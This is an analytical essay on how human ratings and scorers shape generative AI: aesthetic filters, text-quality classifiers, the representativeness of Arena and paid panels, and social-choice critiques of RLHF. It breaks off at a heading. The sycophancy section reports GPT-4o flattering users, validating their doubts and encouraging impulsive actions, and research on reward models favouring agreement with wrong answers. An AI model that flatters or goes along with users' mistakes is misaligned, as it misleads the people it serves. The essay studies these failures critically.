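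The effect on Stable Diffusion was milder than the audit's results at a cut-off of 6.5 might suggest. According to Hugging Face's model card, *Stable Diffusion*, the developers began training the first version without an aesthetic filter, then continued on pictures that scored above 5. For version 1.4, about 63% of the training steps used filtered pictures. In the worked example, a cut-off of 5 keeps 79% of one kind and 50% of the other, a noticeable tilt but far less than a tenfold difference. The median scores for Picasso, Warhol and Dalí are all above 5, so more than half of their works in WikiArt would have passed. Most of the museum's Greek, Egyptian, Islamic and African images would still have failed.

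What a score of 5 means depends on the scorer that produced it. LAION had built an earlier version of the scorer from about 4,000 ratings and, after looking at samples, decided that every picture scoring above 5 was good. About 43% of the English-captioned pictures did. Under the second version, which learned from more ratings, only 25% scored above 5.

LAION had already applied another cut-off, using a similarity score from CLIP to remove pictures that matched their captions poorly. Buschek and Thorp calculate that raising the minimum score by 0.01 would have removed another 937 million pictures, 16% of the dataset.

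A developer can limit the damage by comparing each picture only with others of its kind. Keeping the top 1% of the landscapes and the top 1% of the abstract paintings would leave equal numbers of each. *Wan* (2025), the report on a video generator from Alibaba, describes a similar step. The developers divided their data into 100 clusters of similar material and selected some from each, so that small but important groups would not disappear. But they had already used LAION's scorer to remove low-scoring images, which clustering can't restore. Choosing pictures by score within each cluster would also still favor the kind of picture the scorer rates highly, so a developer might keep only the most photographic-looking abstract paintings.

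### From filter to test and target

Some developers still filter with the scorer. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) kept LAION pictures that scored above 5, and *BlendFusion* (2026) offers the score as an optional check on computer-rendered training images. Others use different scorers. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) used a newer aesthetic predictor built on a different image model. *ContentV* trained its own, as did Wan's developers, who had people score samples from each cluster. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of models for robots and vehicles, describes an in-house model that scores each picture separately for aesthetics and photorealism, which at least lets a developer select for one without the other.

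The scorer is also used to evaluate what models generate. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026), for example, uses it to grade the look of videos from models that simulate robots' surroundings. *VIF-Bench* (2026) compared its scores for 168 generated images with people's ratings of visual quality and found a correlation of 0.50, which means the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. GPT-5's ratings correlated more closely with the scorer's (0.68) than with people's (0.57). *VIF-Bench* treats the agreement between the two automatic measures as support for using an AI judge. The agreement may also mean that both favour the same kind of picture, in which case checking one against the other would not reveal the error.

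In a third use, researchers train a generator to raise the score directly. The scorer then serves as a reward model, and its small preferences matter more because training can amplify them until they dominate the pictures. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) names two typical failures: semantic collapse, in which the pictures stop showing anything recognisable, and diversity collapse, in which they all come to look alike. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), which used LAION's score as its main reward, also checked for lost diversity and for pictures that no longer matched the prompt.

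Raising a picture's score can also change how it depicts people. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the random noise from which a generator starts to raise the finished picture's score on several scorers. With one generator, raising LAION's score sexualized images of women more often than images of men. The effect was largest with PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between pictures. Raising its score increased the share of sexual images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

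Raters' instructions may be partly responsible for such preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that training on people's preferences made generated faces more attractive and less varied, with a shift towards younger, female and lighter-skinned faces. It also found that the wording of the instructions changed how much of this bias the ratings contained. A developer could therefore reduce the bias before training by rewording the instructions, without replacing the raters.

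Users notice this filter most when they want something it scores poorly. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) reports that reward models penalised pictures that correctly followed requests for an unconventional look, and that generators produced conventionally beautiful pictures despite such requests. When a user asks for an ugly or badly lit picture, the raters' average preference replaces the user's own.

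Nobody outside the companies knows how far any of this applies to the leading commercial image generators. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as the source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but the model card for its 2024 model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues suspect that lawsuits and criticism have made developers more secretive. Buschek and Thorp state that Midjourney fine-tuned its generator on LAION's 600 million pictures, but they give no source. A company may also pick up the taste indirectly, because many developers now train on pictures made by other companies' generators, and those pictures may reflect a filter that the developer never used or heard of.

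### The same method for text

Text filters have a similar history that started earlier. In 2019 OpenAI's researchers wanted better text for GPT-2 than a random sample of the web. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe collecting about eight million documents from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) of at least three. Three net votes is a low bar, and a vote could mean that a link was informative or merely funny. Still, the filter excluded any page that nobody on Reddit had shared.

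For GPT-3, a year later, OpenAI automated the selection with a classifier. It scored web pages by their resemblance to examples of good text, which were Wikipedia, books and the Reddit-linked pages collected for GPT-2. The developers kept some low-scoring pages at random, which is another way to stop a filter from removing a whole kind of writing.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas, were more likely to pass. These schools' newspapers may be better edited, but the filter's scores also did not track the factual reliability of news sources or the literary prizes that books had won. If the filter detects quality, it does so in a narrow sense that seems closely tied to how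 much a text resembles what Reddit users shared and Wikipedia editors wrote.

Reddit's influence has lasted, as the filters for DCLM and Olmo 3 were both trained partly on upvoted answers from its Explain Like I'm Five forum. The Olmo developers sorted documents by topic as well as by quality, so they could decide how much of each topic to keep, much as Wan's developers did with clusters of video.

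A newer approach replaces votes with a written instruction. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web text, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama 3 to rate about 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier on those ratings and kept pages that scored 3 or more, which reduced about 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The prompt told the model to focus on material for primary and middle schools, because the researchers didn't want highly technical pages to dominate. A few people set this standard without a community vote. Anyone can read the prompt and dispute its criteria, which isn't possible with an upvote, but it is harder to inspect how Llama 3 applies them.

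The two approaches select different pages, and some developers now combine them. NVIDIA's researchers built the Nemotron-CC collection using the DCLM filter and two classifiers of their own, which they trained on language models' ratings of educational value. They gave each document the highest of its three ratings, so a page can get in by resembling either a popular Reddit answer or a school lesson. A kind of writing is excluded only if all three classifiers rate it low.

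## Whether the people who rate stand for the people who use

Combining several classifiers, as NVIDIA did, lets more kinds of writing into a model's training data. But it doesn't show whether the people whose votes trained those classifiers have tastes similar to those of the model's users. Users usually far outnumber raters, so a developer who relies on raters needs some reason to think they stand for the users.

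### Representation and diversity

A group of raters is representative when its make-up matches that of the population it stands for. If 20% of a chatbot's users are over 60, about 20% of the raters should be too. Whether a group is representative therefore depends on which traits the developer compares and on the population chosen, which could be the chatbot's users, the adults of one country or everyone who reads the output. No sample matches a population on every trait, but it only needs to match on those that affect the ratings, such as age, which may well affect how someone rates a slangy answer.

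A group is diverse when it includes every viewpoint that bears on the task, in whatever proportion. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are blind and listen to its answers through a screen reader. A random panel of 100 users has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes one, that person's dislike of long tables will barely affect the average. A panel with ten blind members would be unrepresentative and would exaggerate how common the complaint is, but it would probably discover the problem.

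A developer needs representative raters to estimate a percentage or find the majority verdict, and diverse raters to find faults or missing options. Pollsters often get both by recruiting extra people from small groups and giving each of them less weight in the average.

### When a few people cast most of the votes

On an open voting site, people choose whether to vote. This self-selection distorts the results when people's reasons for voting are related to what they like. Some people also vote more than others, which can distort the results further.

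Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether they like a style of picture. Fifty are enthusiasts who cast 40 votes each and favour the style 90% of the time. The other 950 cast one vote each and favour it 30% of the time. The enthusiasts cast 2,000 votes, 1,800 of them in favour, and everyone else casts 950, with 285 in favour. In the pooled result, 2,085 of 2,950 votes, or 71%, are in favour. But the average person favours the style only 33% of the time, because 95% of the people favour it just 30% of the time.

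The error is the product of two gaps. The enthusiasts are 5% of the people but cast 68% of the votes, a gap of 63 percentage points, and they favour the style 60 points more often than the others do. This gives an error of 38 points. If the enthusiasts favoured the style only 35% of the time and still cast 68% of the votes, the error would be about 3 points.

Several ways of counting reduce the error:

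| Method | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | 71% |
| Count at most ten votes from each person | 51% |
| Average each person's votes first, then average the people | 33% |
| Average by group, if enthusiasts are really 1% of users | 31% |

The last method is reweighting, also known as post-stratification. The analyst calculates each group's result, multiplies it by the group's true share of the population and adds the products. Here the total is 1% of 90 plus 99% of 30. This requires knowing which group each voter belongs to and each group's share of the population.

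Giving heavy users more weight is sometimes right. If the enthusiasts also make 40 times as many pictures as anyone else, 71% is a fair estimate of how often the style will please whoever is using the generator at a given moment. A company that charges per picture might reasonably care about that figure. But it is a poor guide to what most people want or to choosing the default that newcomers see.

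No method of counting votes can recover the views of people who never vote. If the 1,000 voters come from 10,000 users, the same votes are consistent with a true figure of 12% or 57% for all users, depending on whether the other 9,000 would favour the style 10% or 60% of the time.

Reweighting also fails when the analyst hasn't measured the trait that matters. A survey could match the public perfectly on age even though half of its respondents at every age are enthusiasts, compared with 5% of the public. If 90% of enthusiasts and 30% of everyone else are in favour, the survey result will be 60% in favour instead of 33%, and adjusting the age groups won't change it.

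Real sites vary in how concentrated their votes are. At the extreme, 50 AI enthusiasts gave most of the ratings that went into LAION's filter. In *3D Arena*, Ebert (2025) describes a site where 8,096 users had compared objects that AI systems made from pictures. The median user cast 8 votes and the mean was 15. Ebert sees this as broad participation rather than dominance by a few "super voters". Still, the 3.7% of users who cast more than 50 votes each must account for at least 12% of the total.

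3D Arena also shows how people who look at a product can differ from people who work with it. According to Ebert, professionals in animation and games need clean meshes, which are surfaces built from polygons that they can edit and move. Voters tended to prefer Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured points that look more vivid but are harder to use in later work. One generator could produce both, and its splats scored 78 points higher than its meshes, which amounts to winning about 61% of votes. Giving every voter equal weight would not fix this if few voters build games.

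3D Arena's fraud check could widen such a gap. It flags users whose votes depart too far from the consensus, so a sincere person who votes often and has unusual taste might be flagged. It had flagged only 31 accounts, so the effect on the ranking is probably small.

### Who votes on Arena, and about what

Arena neither recruits nor pays its voters. LMArena, as Arena was called until January 2026, treats this as a strength in its own account of the site. It attributes the votes to "intrinsic motivation", describes some voters as subject experts whom labelling firms couldn't hire, and says the leaderboard reflects "how people actually use AI".

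Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found reasons to doubt the last claim. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI, and the researchers infer that software developers and AI practitioners are over-represented. This is likely, but a count of prompts can't prove it, because a few programmers may have sent many of them. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question that is well known as a chatbot test but that few people would need answered.

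More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, compared with 72.5% overall, even though the two replies often barely differed. Jung and colleagues regard the greeting votes as arbitrary, but some voters may have preferred a warmer hello. Even if the votes were arbitrary, greetings are only about 1% of the prompts, and random votes draw models' scores closer together without favouring any of them. The mix of topics has more influence on which model ranks first.

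Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of 53 topics and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance and server storage, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics. So a leaderboard can mislead a user whose work is unlike the average prompt, even if the voters represent the public perfectly. The researchers built a tool that lets people choose their own weights for the topics, which reweights prompts instead of people.

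The researchers also looked at the voters' expertise, using two AI judges to check answers to mathematical questions that had a definite solution. In the 23% of cases where only one of the two answers was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. This is much better than guessing, but an expert who checked the working should do better. Voters chose wrong answers to questions involving, for example, discounts, taxes and square roots. When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because of how the answers were laid out.

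Arena's voters have also become harder to please. Besides choosing a winner or a tie, they can vote that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

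The researchers considered whether harder prompts, changes to the website or changes in how companies ran the models could explain the trend, but none of them removed it. Changes in who votes don't fully explain it either, because the same voters grew harsher over time, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge an answer against other AI models they have used, so their standard rises as models improve.

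This limits what a sample from one moment can represent. If a developer collected "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels in 2023 and more in 2024, the two sets would reflect different standards, even if the same people supplied them. Enthusiasts may also have different standards from everyone else. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times rejected both answers 2.6 percentage points more often. This could be because practice makes people stricter or because strict people vote more. Chen and colleagues caution that Arena attracts people interested in comparing AI, so the general public's standards may have risen by a different amount.

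Choices between two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change, while outright rejections rose. Rankings therefore stay reliable for longer than pass marks. For pass marks, the researchers propose keeping some unchanged models on the site as a fixed reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, a model's average upward trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

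### An arena without names

In October 2024 the French government opened its own version of Arena, compar:IA, because French speakers had little say in the ratings that train chatbots. French made up only 1.5% of an earlier public collection of Arena conversations. By February 2026 compar:IA had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with 89% of the material in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). It publishes its data. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that rankings from such sites measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy.

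The site needs no account and collects no information on age, job, education or region. This makes it easy for anyone to vote and protects their privacy, but it also rules out both corrections in the worked example. Because the site keeps only short-lived session identifiers, an analyst can't count each person once over several months. The analyst also can't reweight groups without knowing which voters belong to them.

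The information Termignon and colleagues have about compar:IA's visitors suggests a skew. Visitors tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and much of the site's use comes from schools and universities. Science and technology account for 18% of the prompt categories and education for 14%. A national digital-skills programme has added compar:IA to its lessons, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site through it in 2026. That would bring in many people who would never have looked for an AI voting site, but it would also tilt the votes towards the young. Lawyers, doctors and civil servants are probably underrepresented, because the site may publish whatever they type.

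Compar:IA has added viewpoints that Arena mostly lacked, but its team cannot tell whom its voters represent. The team has considered asking voters to volunteer details such as how familiar they are with AI. Even a few broad categories would allow a rough correction for who votes.

### Recruited panels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing whom to ask. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots by people the researchers selected. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on fewer participants, recruited from many more countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset built for Meta, along with a separate opinion survey.

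| Project | People | Source | Traits used for matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the US and UK | Prolific, a site for paid research tasks | Age, ethnicity, politics |
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Prolific | Age, ethnicity and gender, for the US and UK only |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | A data-labelling platform | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 of them |
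| Meta's survey | 15,000 in the same five countries | YouGov, a polling company | Age, gender, education, region, and race in the US |

The projects use the word "balanced" differently. In PRISM it describes the samples outside the US and UK, where Kirk and colleagues sought similar numbers of people from each region of the world. This favours diversity, since the regions differ greatly in population. Zhang and colleagues use "balanced" for the matched part of Community Alignment and reserve "representative" for their survey, which matched people on more traits.

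For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers from 22 groups, so that small groups had enough members to study, and then used census data to reweight each group by its share of the population. Participants chatted about whatever they liked with two unnamed models for at least three turns before choosing between them. Only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical help, compared with 30% on Arena, while health alone made up 12.9%. Paid participants who must think of a topic may not behave like ordinary users either, but the difference from Arena is large.

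Model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The study did not match people on gender, education or income, and all its participants were willing to do paid tasks online, so it may have missed some differences.

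In late 2023, PRISM's participants rated 21 models, and many of their conversations were about values or controversies. Compared with the overall ranking, one model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia and another ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. These shifts look bigger than HUMAINE's, but they are the most extreme cases, not averages, and Kirk and colleagues warn that samples of 100 people produce noisy rankings. PRISM's sample as a whole also leans towards white, western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

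For Meta's survey, Zhang and colleagues wrote answers to everyday prompts that expressed different values, such as religious or secular, and asked people which they preferred. In every country, opinions clustered around the middle, but sizeable minorities preferred each combination of values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the models' answers expressed secular and individualist values, which matched 41% of people's preferences. Because the researchers deliberately wrote answers that differed in values, the survey probably overstates how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

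The survey exposed a problem that no choice of raters can solve. A person who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement might want an answer that draws on faith. If all four answers on offer are secular, that person votes for the best of them, and the reward model gets no data on the missing option. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons. Diversity among the answers matters here as much as diversity among the raters, because without diverse answers even a representative panel would look more secular than it is.

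### How much a skewed sample matters

In the worked example, the error is the product of two gaps, so even a very skewed group of raters causes little error when it agrees with everyone else. Some evidence suggests that this happens often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on HUMAINE, which uses census weights, and Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that it was also the strongest model on average among Arena's self-selected voters. A developer who only wanted to know which model most people liked best would have got the same answer from HUMAINE or Arena.

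The size of HUMAINE's shifts supports this. If two groups ranked 28 models at random, a model's position would differ by about nine places on average. The shift between age groups was 2.8 places, well below that, and some of it is noise because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the method pulls each group's results towards the overall average, which may hide some real disagreement. Heavy voters don't always skew the result either. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, but leaving them out lowered the monthly rise in rejections only from 1.71 to 1.65 points.

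The agreement is weaker in other comparisons. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena at the time, though this may be due to PRISM's controversial topics as well as its participants. When Khalaf and colleagues divided Arena's votes by prompt language, the model that was best on average did much worse in some languages.

Kirk and colleagues tested the harm more directly. They let random panels of PRISM's American raters choose a favourite model, then measured how well that model suited other people. Panels of 10 or 20 made worse choices than panels of 100. Panels of 100 men chose worse for the population than panels drawn from everyone. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who checked only the average would have preferred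 the all-white panels.

Matching raters to users on demographic traits also captures only some of the differences between people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. But people of the same gender also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 within each group. Adding women to an all-male panel would therefore correct a real bias, but a few women could not represent all the others.

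Even a perfectly representative panel would produce an average, and many people's tastes differ from it. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated from about 128,000 English-language Arena votes that 53% of users would be better off with a different model from the one that suits the average user best. Their loss is modest, since giving each person their own best model would win only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone the same one. Choosing from ten finished answers for each person and prompt would win 65%.

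## How combining ratings can skew the result

Even if the raters match the users on every trait that affects taste, cast the same number of votes each, and have settled preferences, the developer still has to combine thousands of their choices into one reward model. The method used can determine which answer scores highest.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats combining ratings as an election and analyses it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions. RLHF most resembles a voting rule from the 18th century.

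### One score for everyone

If r is an answer's score, the Bradley–Terry formula for how often raters will choose answer x over answer y is:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

If all raters had the same taste and differed only through random slips, fitting this formula to their votes would recover that taste. When their tastes differ, the formula treats their disagreement as one person's inconsistency. A group in which 60% always choose the brisk answer looks the same as a single rater who chooses it 60% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this imagined rater a "mythical user".

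The mythical user can have a ranking that no real rater has. Suppose A is a brisk answer, B a gentle one and C a clumsier gentle one. Of 100 raters, 60 rank them A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C.

| Answer | Share won against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
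| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against each of the other answers. B has the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the votes if raters compare each pair equally often. These scores rank the answers B, A, C, a ranking that no rater holds. They also predict that A will beat B 42% of the time, when it actually wins 60%.

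Halpern and colleagues prove that the two methods always rank answers in the same order if the developer has unlimited votes and the reward model can give each answer any score. The best-fitting model predicts each answer's actual win rate. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

If the developer removes C, A wins 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. With C included, B wins only if more than a third of B's comparisons are against C, assuming that A and B are compared with C equally often. Whoever chooses which answers raters compare therefore has some control over the result.

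A language model often writes those answers, and it tends to produce many versions of the same idea. Halpern and colleagues explain that these near-duplicates can change the scores of other answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but the developer must first decide what counts as similar.

Many developers keep only the majority verdict on each pair, which also reverses the result. A comes first because it wins both of its pairs, even though B would come first if the developer kept the percentages from the same votes.

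### Whether B deserves to win

There is a good case for B. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over intense support, which is a reasonable aim for a chatbot that answers strangers. Including C is also informative, because the 40 raters put even that clumsy gentle answer above the brisk one, which suggests they dislike the brisk one a good deal.

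Critics say the Borda rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Another objection is that the rule picks B when C is on the list but A when C is absent, even though B is just as good a compromise either way. If the developer wants compromises, it seems odd to choose them only when there is a third answer.

Rankings alone can't show which answer would satisfy people more on average. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A, the other 40 prefer answer B, and satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. If the 60 get 1 from A and the 40 get 0, A's average is 0.6. If the 40 get 1 from B and the 60 get 0.9, B's average is 0.94, and it is clearly the better choice. But if the 60 get only 0.1 from B, its average is 0.46, and A is better. The raters would rank the answers the same way in both cases.

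### How training enlarges a lead

The standard form of RLHF trains a model to maximize its reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward ÷ penalty weight), so the reward dominates when the penalty weight is small.

Suppose a model starts out giving brisk and gentle answers equally often, and raters prefer the brisk ones 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which is about 58 to 1. The model then gives the brisk answer 98% of the time.

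| Penalty weight | Brisk answers after a 51–49 vote | After a 60–40 vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% |

Only a penalty weight of 1 reproduces the vote. If brisk answers had started at 10% instead of half, the 60–40 vote and a weight of 0.1 would still have raised them above 85%. With the same weight and equal starting shares, the model in the three-answer example would give B about 95% of the time and the majority's favourite about 5%. Real training only approximates these figures because developers have limited data and computing power, but it shifts the shares in the same direction.

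The same process can increase sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added user pressure, such as a tentative wrong guess, to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeable answers scored higher on average. The reward models usually favoured the correction, but training could still reinforce agreement with the mistake on the remaining questions.

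To test this, the researchers had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot agree with the mistake more often when the reward model favoured agreement, and less often when it favoured correction.

Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with Arena's votes and ChatGPT's thumbs-up buttons.

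OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, partly because of such ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the earlier version on April 28.

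The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't say how much each change contributed, so the case is only moderate evidence against the votes themselves.

The GPT‑4o update is stronger evidence against relying on votes to check a model. Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A perfectly representative group might have liked it too, if most people enjoy agreement in the moment. After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which a vote on a single reply measures poorly.

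Sycophancy remains common on some subjects. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic that found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38% of those about spirituality.

### Satisfaction that votes don't reveal

Gölz and colleagues studied how much satisfaction users can lose because votes don't record how strongly people feel. They measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means users might get only half the satisfaction available.

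The analysis assumes that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that each person chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. A consistency factor, β, determines how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. When β is 5, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, but chooses an answer worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in only 62%.

Suppose one answer gives 20% of users full satisfaction, scored as 1, and everyone else none. Each of the other answers gives that 20% nothing and the remaining 80% a satisfaction of 0.1. The first answer's average satisfaction is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08. But at a factor of 5, it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% choose it 38% of the time. If each user votes only once, even a million votes would barely distinguish it from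 the others.

Gölz and colleagues used a population like this one to prove a limit on every method with one vote per user. They also calculated how bad RLHF could be without the penalty for departing from the original model.

| Consistency factor | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit on RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
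| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss is larger when raters are more reliable, because their votes reveal less about how much they care. Raters who sometimes choose the worse answer do so less often when the difference matters more to them, while a perfectly reliable rater votes the same way whether the difference is trivial or large.

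The limits also apply to Arena's leaderboard, which uses the same kind of fit, so its top model could be considerably less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. This calculation assumes the worst possible population of voters, and doesn't show that Arena's ranking is wrong.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how standard fitting can discount people with strong preferences. In its example, 70% of users mildly prefer an answer and 30% strongly dislike it. The fitted model favours the answer however intense the dislike becomes. The paper's alternative trains the reward model to predict which answer most raters choose, regardless of the size of the majority. In a simulation with AI stand-ins for real people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

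The new method's guarantee requires preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average. The 70–30 example is lopsided, and the new method would get it wrong too, because most of the votes still favour the disliked answer.

Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF's distortion can be much larger when the penalty is included, growing exponentially with the consistency factor. In their example, nearly every comparison includes a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The votes show how the other answers do against the popular one, but very little about how they compare with each other. The penalty prevents training from making the popular answer common, so the model ends up giving a bad answer from among the others.

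*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a reply that shares an author with the original paper, is more favourable to RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the original model gives. When the two match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper's lay summary describes the loss from a mismatch as fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

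The paper's subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", meaning it does reasonably well on average satisfaction. This counters the claim that disagreement among users is enough to make RLHF fail badly. It also gives developers a reason to collect votes on their own model's answers rather than reuse votes on another model's. But even the best possible guarantee allows a large loss when raters are consistent, and a good average can hide a group that is poorly served.

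*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) addresses this last problem. Its method gives people different answers depending on which groups they belong to. This extends the best guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up before training, even if the groups overlap.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated vote per person. The worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction that the best single policy for that group would have given it (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% (a distortion of 1.28) under a method that treats everyone alike. The guarantee requires more votes when a group is small, and the developer has to know who belongs to it. If membership is unrelated to people's preferences, the worst-case guarantee does not improve.

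Developers could also collect more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split into two opposing camps, since both produce a 50–50 vote. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong the preference is.

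A developer with separate information about each person could limit how much anyone loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise average satisfaction while capping the harm to any individual or group. Someone still has to choose the cap, and a stricter one may reduce average satisfaction.

### Choosing by lottery

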